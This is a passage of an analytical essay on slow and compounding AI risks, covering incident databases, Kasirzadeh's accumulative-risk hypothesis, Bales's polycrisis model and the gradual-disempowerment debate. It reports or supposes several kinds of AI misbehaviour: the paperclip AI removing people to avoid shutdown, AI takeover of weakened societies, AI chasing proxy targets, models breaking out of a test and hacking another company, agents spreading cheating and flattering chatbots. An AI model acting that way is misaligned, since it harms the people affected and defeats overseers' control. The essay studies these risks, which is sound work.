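Narayanan and Kapoor also name exceptions. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they accept that a company could become so large that its failure does enormous damage before the market punishes it. They say that harm from social media, unlike harm from self-driving cars, is hard to trace to a product, and that regulators have been slow to act on it. In such cases the usual correction fails because nobody can identify the fault or the penalty comes too late. Their whole view, they say, is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

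### What incident counts can show

Recorded AI incidents have risen sharply. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection that human editors check, recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, searches the news automatically and finds many more. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total so far, with a six-month average of 326.

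These are counts of reports, and to get failure rates we would have to divide them by something like the number of uses. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% in 2025, but if AI use rose by more than that, as most measures suggest, recorded incidents per use fell. The same problem affects comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. But OpenAI's products also have an enormous number of users, and databases based on news reports overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to the study.

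The share of incidents that reach a database can also change. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. To use invented numbers, if each filter lets through 80% of cases, 26% of incidents reach the database. Raising each filter's rate to 90% would bring that to 53%, roughly doubling the count even if the true number of failures stayed the same.

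Reporting can also become less complete as failures become familiar. A chatbot inventing a legal case was news in 2023, but a newspaper may not report the thousandth example. Because reports can arrive months after the event, the most recent months also look safer than they were.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adapts some of the methods epidemiologists use to handle similar problems when they track diseases. It divides the number of incidents by an estimate of how many people were exposed, corrects for reporting delays and uses Google searches to help separate real changes in risk from bursts of public attention. For most uses of AI, the corrected rate is unreliable because the estimate of exposure is poor.

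Surveys have a clearer denominator. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders in many countries, though not in China, about AI incidents in their organisations. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported at least one incident. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. One explanation is that each organisation used AI more. The group is small, and companies may not know about all their incidents, so this is only weak evidence that failures are growing within organisations that already have them.

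Records of near misses would be more useful than news reports because they include failures that somebody caught in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that aviation has a mature, confidential system for reporting near misses, while healthcare AI and content moderation have nothing as standardised. A hospital that logged every AI recommendation its doctors overruled could calculate how often the AI errs and how often people catch it. It could then see whether a rise in harm came from worse software or less careful checking, which would help distinguish flaws in the technology from drift.

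*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The resulting data should be more complete than news coverage, but the number of recorded incidents could jump simply because reporting became compulsory.

Even complete incident reporting would miss harm that builds up without a distinct incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, says that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a reportable event. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and reasonable, but together they could make it harder for the person to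 consider other explanations. Li and colleagues stress that repeated use can also help people and does not prove harm. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and compare them with similar people who use AI less.

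## Slow loss of resilience: the accumulative risk hypothesis

Harm that never produces a distinct incident may still leave a society less able to cope with the next shock. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is a theory of existential catastrophe based on this possibility. She contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, in which the danger is an abrupt event caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

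### Two routes to catastrophe

In the best-known decisive scenario, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people ask a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It can't make paperclips if they switch it off, so it gets rid of the people and turns everything within reach into paperclips. The scenario relies on the claims that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and stay switched on.

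The accumulative route does not require superintelligence. Many AI systems each cause limited disruption in the economy, politics or the military, and together they gradually weaken society's resilience. Eventually, an event that a more resilient society would have survived causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much, and to the build-up of nuclear weapons. But a build-up can be reversed, as happened with nuclear warheads, whose global stock has fallen by more than four fifths since the mid-1980s.

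Either route can end in sudden catastrophe. The last event is enough to cause it on the decisive route because the AI is so strong, and on the accumulative route because society has become so weak.

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other, to divide both routes into four stages:

1. Perturbation: something goes wrong in one place, such as a bug in an AI model.
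2. Propagation: the trouble reaches other systems, as when a small trading error sets off automated responses across a market.
3. Amplification: the trouble grows as it spreads. A government might respond to protests against surveillance with more surveillance, which causes more protests.
4. Transition: past a tipping point, the whole system changes abruptly, like glass that shatters under rising pressure.

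| Stage | Decisive route | Accumulative route |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | One superintelligence | Many AI systems with local effects |
| Propagation | Reaches almost every part of society | Follows particular links between some parts of society |
| Amplification | The AI's resources help it gain more | Disruptions worsen each other, and society becomes less able to correct them |
| Transition | The AI overwhelms all resistance | A further shock tips a weakened society |

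Some small-scale evidence supports the middle stages, such as the cheating that spread among Vaid's agents. Evidence that AI could take a whole society through all four stages is much harder to find, and Kasirzadeh offers a scenario instead.

### A scenario for 2040

She calls the scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI assistants help run homes, cities and businesses by 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

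Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as well. Governments are too busy at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh supports some of these steps with research and only narrates others:

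| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| AI manipulates people's beliefs | Research on recommendation systems and persuasion, though not at this scale |
| Surveillance spreads and people censor themselves | Spyware cases in Greece and Poland, and a study of self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe |
| Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens | A study of AI-designed toxic chemicals, which are not pathogens |
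| Nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs disappear | Economic research on automation, but no derivation of the figure |
| One attack cuts power on three continents | Narrated |
| Blackouts lead to a crash, riots and wars | General models of cascades, but otherwise narrated |
| Humanity cannot recover | Narrated |

The best-supported steps come early in the scenario and describe harms that most people already accept. The steps that turn those harms into an existential catastrophe have the least support. The pathogens play no part in the ending, although they might be the scenario's most direct threat to human survival.

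The scenario's trigger is also too large to illustrate Kasirzadeh's theory that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the years of accumulated damage. A better illustration would apply the same small shock to the societies of 2025 and 2040, and explain why only the second collapses.

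### A valley that grows shallower

In the ball-and-valley picture, the accumulative hypothesis is true only if each push leaves the valley a little shallower. A simple model with invented numbers shows how that could happen.

Suppose AI does *d* units of damage to society each year, for example by eroding trust or skills. People repair the damage at a rate of 40% a year while there is little of it. But damage also weakens the institutions that do the repairs, and at 100 units they stop working altogether. If *D* is the damage outstanding, it grows each year by

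*d* − 0.4*D*(1 − *D*/100)

Repairs are fastest when *D* is 50, at 10 units a year. If new damage stays below that rate, repairs can keep pace with it, and the outstanding damage settles at a steady level:

| New damage per year | Damage settles at | Sudden extra damage that causes collapse | Time for half of a small shock to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 71 | 2.5 years |
| 9 | 34 | 32 | 5.5 years |
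| 9.9 | 45 | 10 | 17 years |
| 11 | Never settles | None needed | It never fades |

The third column is the distance from the ball to the ridge. When new damage rises by a tenth, from 9 to 9.9 units a year, the largest shock that society can absorb shrinks by about two thirds. At 11 units a year, society collapses without any shock, but this takes about 40 years.

The collapse depends on the assumption that damage weakens repair. If people repaired 40% of the damage each year, however much there was, then with 11 new units a year the total would settle at 27.5, and society would recover from a shock of any size. Kasirzadeh claims that disruptions reduce society's capacity to correct itself but doesn't measure the effect. Her hypothesis depends more on whether this effect exists and how strong it is than on the number of harms AI causes.

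Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, describe a similar mechanism at a global scale. In their stress-trigger-crisis model, a stress builds over years or decades and reduces a system's resilience. A trigger, which lasts from seconds to weeks, then pushes the weakened system into crisis. For example, several seasons of drought are a stress on a forest, and the lightning that ignites it is a trigger. During Canada's worst wildfire season on record, in 2023, several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires, a mistake the researchers call "trigger fixation". They argue that triggers are largely unpredictable but that people can track stresses.

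Their list of 14 global stresses includes the spread of AI, which by their count affects six of nine vital systems, including energy, food and the economy. They acknowledge that such counts measure how widely a stress is felt, not how severe it is. They define a stress as something that demonstrably weakens a system's ability to recover, which should make recoveries slower or more expensive. But the sources they recommend for tracking AI are mostly incident databases, along with a tracker of cyberattacks and an index of companies' safety efforts, and none of these is designed to measure how well society recovers. AI plausibly belongs on the list, but they have not shown that it meets their definition.

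### Early-warning signals

The last column of the table suggests a way to detect a shallower valley before the ball leaves it. Recovery from small shocks slows as a tipping point approaches, which researchers call critical slowing down. Measuring this directly requires a clear shock and a known normal state. Real systems often have neither, so researchers usually look for indirect signs in ordinary fluctuations.

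Suppose a share *a* of any disturbance remains a month later, and new random disturbances with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup> arrive every month. The correlation between one month's reading and the next is then *a*, and the variance of the readings is

*σ*<sup>2</sup> / (1 − *a*<sup>2</sup>)

If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples even though the disturbances are no larger. Rising correlation and variance are the two most common early-warning signals.

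In one of the best tests, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers destabilised a lake's food web by gradually adding top predators over three years, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This was a success, but the researchers knew which lake to watch and what they had done to it.

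Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed 229 papers that had applied such signals to real data. About 68% reported success, 3% reported failure, and the rest had mixed or inconclusive results. The success rate may be inflated. The reviewers warn that journals prefer positive results and that most studies looked for signals after the researchers knew a tipping point had occurred. Researchers had also used 65 different indicators, 44 of them only once. If someone tries ten independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

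*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that common indicators can have high error rates even under favourable assumptions. The signals also appear before some smooth, reversible changes, and may not appear at all if a large shock tips a system that was still fairly stable. The ecologist Marten Scheffer, who helped popularise the signals, now prefers to call them "indicators of resilience". According to Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, he thinks nobody can predict a shift, because chance plays a part, but that people can measure whether a system is losing vitality.

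Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for the signals in a yearly record of building activity in what is now the southwestern United States. Building became slower to recover from interruptions before all but one of the major transformations of Pueblo society. The exception was one of the largest upheavals in the record, the departure of farmers from the Four Corners region in the late 1200s, which the researchers link to drought and conflict with outsiders.

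A similar test for AI could track how long organisations take to restore services after outages of comparable size. If recoveries slowed as organisations relied more on AI, that would support the accumulative hypothesis, and faster recoveries would count against it. Ageing computers could also slow recoveries, so the test would need to compare heavy users of AI with organisations that use it little.

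### Whether societies recover

The Pueblo record also contains many recoveries. According to an article from the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, building quickly returned to normal after other interruptions. Kasirzadeh allows for such recoveries. In her main diagram, the line for accumulative risk zigzags but still trends towards greater fragility. The diagram is an illustration, so this trend is an assumption.

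The COVID-19 pandemic had mixed effects on resilience. Lawrence and colleagues argue that health systems returned to roughly their old state but with more staff burnout and vaccine misinformation, which make another crisis more likely. But the pandemic also led to faster ways to develop vaccines. Whether it made the world more or less resilient overall depends on how one weighs these changes, and counting only the harms would decide the answer in advance.

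Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes how banks reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. For a long time, banks that ran short could borrow from others, so the growing weakness caused no failure large enough to prompt stricter rules. After the 2008 crisis, central banks made much more use of stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe shock. People repaired some of the damage, but only after a disaster had revealed it, and they would not have that chance after a collapse that nobody could recover from.

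Permanence is therefore the hardest part of the hypothesis to establish, and the first of two objections that Kasirzadeh considers is about it. The objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects, so a collapse brought on by AI need not be an existential catastrophe. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did.

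The reply gives a good reason to expect a wider collapse but not a permanent one. Connections also help societies recover, because regions that still work can send food, equipment and experts to those that don't. Kasirzadeh's case would be stronger if every region failed at once and none could help the others. Even then, the survivors would have books, tools and farmland, and she doesn't explain why their descendants could never rebuild.

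Mass surveillance, also part of her scenario, is a better candidate for permanent loss. A government that could detect every opponent might last a very long time, because stabilising feedback would hold society in a state most people wanted to leave. But the blackouts and wars in her scenario would destroy the electricity supply and working computers that such a government would need. It is therefore better to treat surveillance and collapse as separate routes to catastrophe.

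The other objection is that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to be useful, since nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions add up. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is an advantage because it makes the hypothesis more realistic than the paperclip story, and that it makes it necessary to monitor thresholds and warning signs. She is right that a simple model can mislead, but complexity alone doesn't make an account realistic, and she leaves both the thresholds and the simulations to future work. The history of early-warning signals suggests that monitoring could reveal a loss of resilience in particular systems, such as banks or power grids, but probably not the date of a collapse.

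She concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That doesn't make them equally likely, because the decisive route depends on a superintelligence that people can't control, while the accumulative route depends on widespread damage that outpaces repair, followed by permanent collapse. She also mentions a weaker version of her view, which concerns catastrophes that humanity could eventually recover from. This version avoids the objection about permanence and is much easier to defend.

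### If AI stopped improving

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, a halt in AI progress might not make people safe. Vredenburgh made this point in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, in a response to a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that sorted the ways humanity might survive AI into four "survival stories". In one, the technical plateau, the technology reaches a limit before it becomes dangerous. In the others, people ban dangerous AI, give powerful AI safe goals, or reliably detect and disable any system that goes wrong.

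Vredenburgh objects that a technical plateau would end only the decisive risk. Organisations could keep spreading existing AI through the economy, politics and the military, and these connected systems could become more fragile even if no model ever improved. She also doubts that an accident would prompt a ban in time. Like the banks before 2008, a weakening system may absorb its failures until it is close to the tipping point, so the public may never see a warning. (She has a separate worry that a rule of precaution would not catch such risks, because each new use of AI adds so little.)

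In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say their model already covers this case because it looks far ahead. If fairly weak AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years, they would not count that future as a technical plateau, since the AI would have proved powerful enough to destroy humanity. They add that slow and sudden risks can combine, since AI systems might gradually accumulate power and then destroy humanity all at once. That case doesn't fit neatly under either of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses.

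The reply makes their model consistent, but it also makes a plateau much harder to recognise. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI stops improving, and that in a tenth of those futures the existing AI eventually destroys humanity anyway. By their definition, the chance of a technical plateau is then only 18%. Nobody could tell the two kinds of future apart by checking whether new models had stopped improving, so Vredenburgh's practical point still holds.

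A halt would probably still reduce the accumulative risk. Developers would stop introducing new flaws with each model and could keep fixing old ones, and institutions would have more time to adapt. But Cappelen and colleagues note that AI becomes harder to remove the more widely people use it. If use kept growing after capability stopped increasing, society could become more dependent on AI even as AI became more reliable.

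The philosophers also disagree about what counts as an existential risk. Vredenburgh would include a future in which people survive but AI systems take so many resources that human lives are barely worth living. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition left this out but doubt that it is likely. They question why AI would stop at reducing people to subsistence if competition for resources had led it that far.

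### Slow harms and social media

Evidence from social media bears on an earlier part of the argument, the claim that repeated use of a technology can change people even if each use is harmless. Li and colleagues argue in their position paper that safety research tends to miss such changes. They call this trajectory neglect. People underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single incidents or single answers. Gradual changes are also hard to attribute to the technology, since someone who becomes lonelier while using a chatbot may be using it because they are lonely.

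The research cited for this view supports a modest version of it. Brady and colleagues (2021) found that people whose expressions of moral outrage won approval on social media were more likely to express outrage later. Such feedback could change what people write even if every post complies with the platform's rules. But the study measured what people expressed, not how angry they felt. Beyens and colleagues (2020) found that social media use was associated with better well-being for some teenagers, worse well-being for others, and little or no difference for the rest. An average could therefore hide harm to a minority, but the finding also counts against any claim that heavy use harms everyone.

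Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots could have stronger effects than social media. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a reply to one person's latest objection, remember what that person said last month, and use it in a conversation about something else. They present this as a hypothesis. The direct evidence on chatbots is recent and mixed:

- In a three-week study, people who used a chatbot that tended to agree with them came to find real conversations less satisfying.
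- In a four-week randomised study, the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the extra use may not have been the cause.
- Another group of studies found that AI companions made people feel less lonely for a while.

None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether effects accumulate. Suppose a chatbot lowers someone's trust in other people by half a point a month on a 100-point scale. If none of the loss fades, it reaches 60 points after ten years. If half of the accumulated loss fades every month, it never exceeds one point. A study that ended after the first month would find the same half-point loss in both cases.

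Kasirzadeh's route to catastrophe requires more than a lasting effect on individuals. Researchers would also have to show that less trusting people make institutions slower to recover from shocks. Social media could provide a test, because it spread at different times in different places and has been widely used for well over a decade.

Li and colleagues also describe how risks might interact over many conversations with the same chatbot. A chatbot that always agrees may encourage someone to come back and confide more, and whoever controls it could then use those confidences to manipulate that person. They stress that no study has yet established this whole sequence. Detecting it could require researchers to read months of private conversations, and Li and colleagues warn that a safety system that collected them all would create a new threat to privacy.

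## From interacting harms to catastrophe

A chatbot that wins someone's confidence and then helps another person manipulate them combines two harms in a single life. Bales is concerned with harms that combine across a whole society, and he divides his polycrisis model into three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several harms that it is natural and useful to consider separately.
- INTERACTION: These harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.
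- CATASTROPHE: The combined damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe or to amount to one.

Bales begins from a world much like today's. He assumes that no single actor dominates, that change is slow enough for people using AI tools to keep up, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit, as the hypothetical paperclip maximizer does. AI still becomes rapidly more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. These assumptions apply only at the start of the scenario, and later events can break them.

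When he finished the paper in February 2025, he assumed that agents would not adopt radically unexpected strategies in pursuit of harmless-looking goals. The assumption has looked somewhat weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company, though this was far less extreme than conquering the world to make paperclips.

HARMS, by contrast, has become easier to defend. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He described language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary, but 14 months later Anthropic restricted access to a model because it was so good at hacking.

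INTERACTION also depends on how an analyst separates the harms. Counting Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as two harms would not be useful. But if a fraudulent email helps a thief empty a bank account, the analyst will find a strong interaction if the email and the theft are counted separately, and none if they are counted as one harm.

### Four ways to weaken a society's defences

Bales argues for INTERACTION from a general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others. He relies on this rather than on particular pairs of harms, such as cyberattacks that could spread the knowledge needed to make AI-designed weapons. The mechanism is close to Kasirzadeh's loss of resilience, but Bales describes four specific ways it could happen.

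AI could break the social contract by raising unemployment and inequality. Bales draws on Peter Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of states, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They argue, broadly, that inequality drives more people to compete for a place in the elite. Some who fail try to overthrow the elite, with support from people alienated by inequality, and the conflict weakens the state.

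People are already resisting AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, mentions strikes by creative workers who demanded rules on AI, hunger strikes, and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier generations were. That fits the idea of a frustrated would-be elite. But societies also renegotiate the social contract through strikes and bargaining, and Jedlička says the protests are too small to halt AI's spread. The protests show discontent, but they are much weaker evidence that any state is losing its capacity to act.

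Exhausted capacity is easier to model. Suppose a government has one emergency team, which can resolve ten incidents a month on average. If incidents arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average number still unresolved as

*λ* / (10 − *λ*)

where *λ* is the number that arrive each month. Four cyberattacks a month would leave an average of 0.7 unresolved, and five AI accidents a month would leave 1. If the team has to deal with both, the average is 9, more than five times the sum of the separate backlogs. No cyberattack causes an accident in this example. The harms compound because they compete for the same team.

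Bales's real-world example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. The rush to patch flaws found by AI in autumn 2026 put a similar but much smaller strain on defenders. The outage that followed the NSA's patches lasted only three days, so the system was strained but not exhausted.

Elites could also fail to act because their money protects them. Someone who can afford a private hospital suffers less when an AI accident closes a public one, so they may know less about the problem and have less reason to fix it. The events of 2026 offer limited support for this. The November outages disrupted a large bank and several airlines, and even rich people rely on the same air traffic control as everyone else. The heads of AI companies are also aware of the dangers, since Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if their competitors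 paused too. Their incentives may be a bigger problem than ignorance. The idea that wealth shields elites is more convincing for slow harms such as falling wages, which shareholders in AI companies can avoid and may even profit from.

Finally, AI could degrade the information that people need to agree on problems and solve them. Disinformation can spread false beliefs and lead people to distrust reliable sources. According to the research Bales cites, by early 2025 text from language models was roughly as persuasive as text by people, but the effect of disinformation campaigns on elections had plausibly been small.

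The November outages were a small test of whether a society can still establish what went wrong. Many people blamed AI at first. Less than three weeks later, Congress had a detailed, though partly disputed, account of the router behind the grounded flights. That is fairly reassuring, but investigators could inspect the router, and it is much harder to establish whether chatbots are making people lonelier.

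These four reasons to accept INTERACTION are not independent. Inequality contributes both to a broken social contract and to the insulation of elites, so evidence against rising inequality would weaken the case for both. The mechanisms can also offset each other, because unrest might frighten elites into acting.

### Harms that prompt a better response

Bales sets aside interactions that reduce harm, such as a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation, because he expects harmful ones to dominate in the worst scenarios. This expectation is almost true by definition, since a scenario ends badly only if the helpful responses were too weak or too late.

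The emergency team example shows how much this omission matters. Suppose the government responds to a bad year by expanding the team so that it can resolve 15 incidents a month. With four cyberattacks and five accidents a month, the average backlog falls from 9 to 1.5. That is slightly less than the combined backlog of 1.7 if the original team had faced each harm separately. The same two harms can therefore compound, or do less harm together than separately, depending on how people respond to them.

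Evidence for INTERACTION would have to include those responses. A study could compare how quickly governments deal with ordinary emergencies before and after a serious AI incident. If governments were slower afterward, that would suggest the incident had used up capacity. If they were faster, that would suggest it had prompted people to build more.

### Three routes to existential catastrophe

Of the routes to catastrophe that Bales describes, extreme concentration of power involves human rulers most directly. A few people, companies or countries gain most of AI's benefits and use them to gain more. Surveillance and autonomous weapons help them keep control, while disinformation makes it harder for others to organise against them. The result could be a world of totalitarian states, giant monopolies or a handful of superpowers. Bales argues that even if life in such a world were tolerable,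 it would be unlikely to lead to the flourishing future humanity might otherwise have had.

Three of the mechanisms that lead to this route leave governments less able to act, but a totalitarian state has to be very capable. Bales acknowledges the tension and suggests that some states might grow weaker while others grow stronger, or that a weak state might fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. Either could happen, but each adds a step to the argument.

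In systemic control loss, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is better, faster or cheaper, and groups that refuse lose out to groups that don't. Many of these AI systems serve narrow interests, such as one company's profits. Others pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as GDP, instead of what people value. In Bales's toy example, a researcher who wants more citations publishes papers with errors, because other researchers will cite the papers when correcting them. An AI that was much better at reaching its targets could do similar things on a far larger scale. People might find it hard to intervene, since they would have lost skills and any group that withdrew alone would fall behind.

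The last route is a deliberate takeover by AI systems. Sceptics doubt that an AI would be both capable enough to defeat humanity and power-hungry enough to risk trying. Bales replies that an AI would need less capability and less desire for power to take over a weakened society. AI systems that already ran most institutions would need to seize little more, and divided, distrustful people would be slower to stop them. Power may also be easier to seize when only a few people hold it. Some historians use this to explain why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was more dispersed.

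A polycrisis might also make people warier of AI, which would make a takeover harder. Bales doubts that this would outweigh the loss of capacity, but he offers no evidence on the size of either effect.

Bales's definition of CATASTROPHE has another gap. It requires the interacting harms to cause a catastrophe, but a catastrophe might have happened without the interactions. All three claims could be true even if one powerful AI would have taken over anyway. To show that a polycrisis was to blame, someone would have to argue that the takeover would have failed, or been much less likely, in a healthier society. Bales concentrates on such cases, but his definition does not exclude others.

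### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea behind systemic control loss in much more detail. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, which limits how badly they can treat people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

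In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP went to workers. Most people can influence what companies produce because they have money to spend, and most of them earn it by working. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and the leverage of being able to strike. This could begin before AI can do the work, because people have less reason to train for a job they expect a machine to take.

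Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could be mistaken for success. As a hypothetical example, suppose people direct 95% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 5%. If human-directed spending grows by 3% a year and AI-directed spending by 30%, people will have 81% more to spend after 20 years but will direct only 15% of the total.

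States would similarly lose their dependence on their citizens. Governments funded by oil tend to be less responsive to their citizens than governments funded by taxing them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be similarly unresponsive. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they had any effect.

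In their account, culture is a collection of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now these ideas and practices have needed human hosts, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to each other would weaken that limit. A small example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts online, later models learned from the posts, and people found that a few lines of text could make other companies' models imitate it. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

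Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt the usual expectation that these systems will keep correcting each other, as when a government regulates a company. One system's influence on another can do harm as easily as good. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also make people depend more on another. If AI eliminated most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would replace the lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and their votes might be all that protected the payments.

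These losses of influence partly interact, since people who lose influence over the economy are more likely to lose influence over the state. They also partly share a cause, because competition gives both companies and governments a reason to replace people. The interaction and the shared cause need different remedies. Limits on lobbying would weaken the link between companies and the state, but would do little about an arms race that pushes governments to automate their own forces.

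### Whether the owners of AI would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a rough essay on an online forum, gives the most detailed criticism. It accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the AI's owners, who by default will be people. They could hire AI systems to invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. On this view, the likely result is a world run by a small human elite, which is the same as Bales's first route.

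The essay raises a good question: how would the heads of leading states and AI companies lose control? There are few of them, they have strong reasons to keep their power, and they could ask a trustworthy AI where their choices were leading. After a couple of days with the paper, the author guesses that all humans losing power, even with AI that does what people want, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

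Kulveit replied in the comments on the essay that people may formally own something without really controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Kulveit also expects an institution's AI to serve the institution, and he thinks presidents and chief executives already serve their organisations more than they direct them. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France both fought to keep it and were executed.

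The example supports both sides. It shows that a title can last long after the power behind it has gone, but also that powerful people notice the loss and resist. For the elite to lose control without resisting, something would have to stop them from noticing or caring.

The essay tries to construct such a story, which its author found more convincing than expected. About 20 leading AI companies compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they already do. Each company gives its AI more freedom because cautious companies lose ground. But the story requires AI that is slightly misaligned without seeking power, and the author thinks this condition might not last, since millions of AI researchers could be working to correct the misalignment. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the condition is not demanding, because today's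 systems are already misaligned to some degree.

They also disagree about timing. The essay suggests that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues think the process weakens people's ability to correct it. Waiting makes sense if people learn faster than they lose influence, but neither side has measured either rate.

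### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička raises a different objection, that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and imagine a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict over AI similar to that over earlier machines. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed the power looms that threatened their livelihoods, and in the 1830s farm labourers did the same to threshing machines.

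Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, redistribution and protest but expect them to fail or backfire. His historical cases also do not show that resistance works, since by his own account the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Conflict could also add to the damage. He thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI.

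His stronger point is that countries differ. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent", but the European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies. The same process would have to overcome very different institutions. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that countries which hold back could end up poorer and weaker than those that don't. Whether that happens depends on whether the economic advantage of replacing people with AI is large enough to overcome a determined government.

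*Memetic Capture* (2026) suggests why people might not resist at all. Workers can tell when they have lost their jobs. But culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changed the culture, people might feel that they had changed their own minds. This is possible, but a lack of complaints is not evidence for it, because people also do not complain when nothing is wrong. Researchers could test it better by comparing how values change over several years in similar groups that rely on AI to different degrees.

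*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, describes an earlier stage. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. Suppose a journalist lets a chatbot decide what a story should emphasise, and publishes twice as much as a colleague who decides for herself. If readers and employers reward the faster journalist, the news will increasingly reflect choices made by chatbots instead of journalists. Individual habits will change the whole profession this way only if the faster work is rewarded, so researchers would need to study who wins the competition as well as what people type into a chatbot.

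### From disruption to permanent loss

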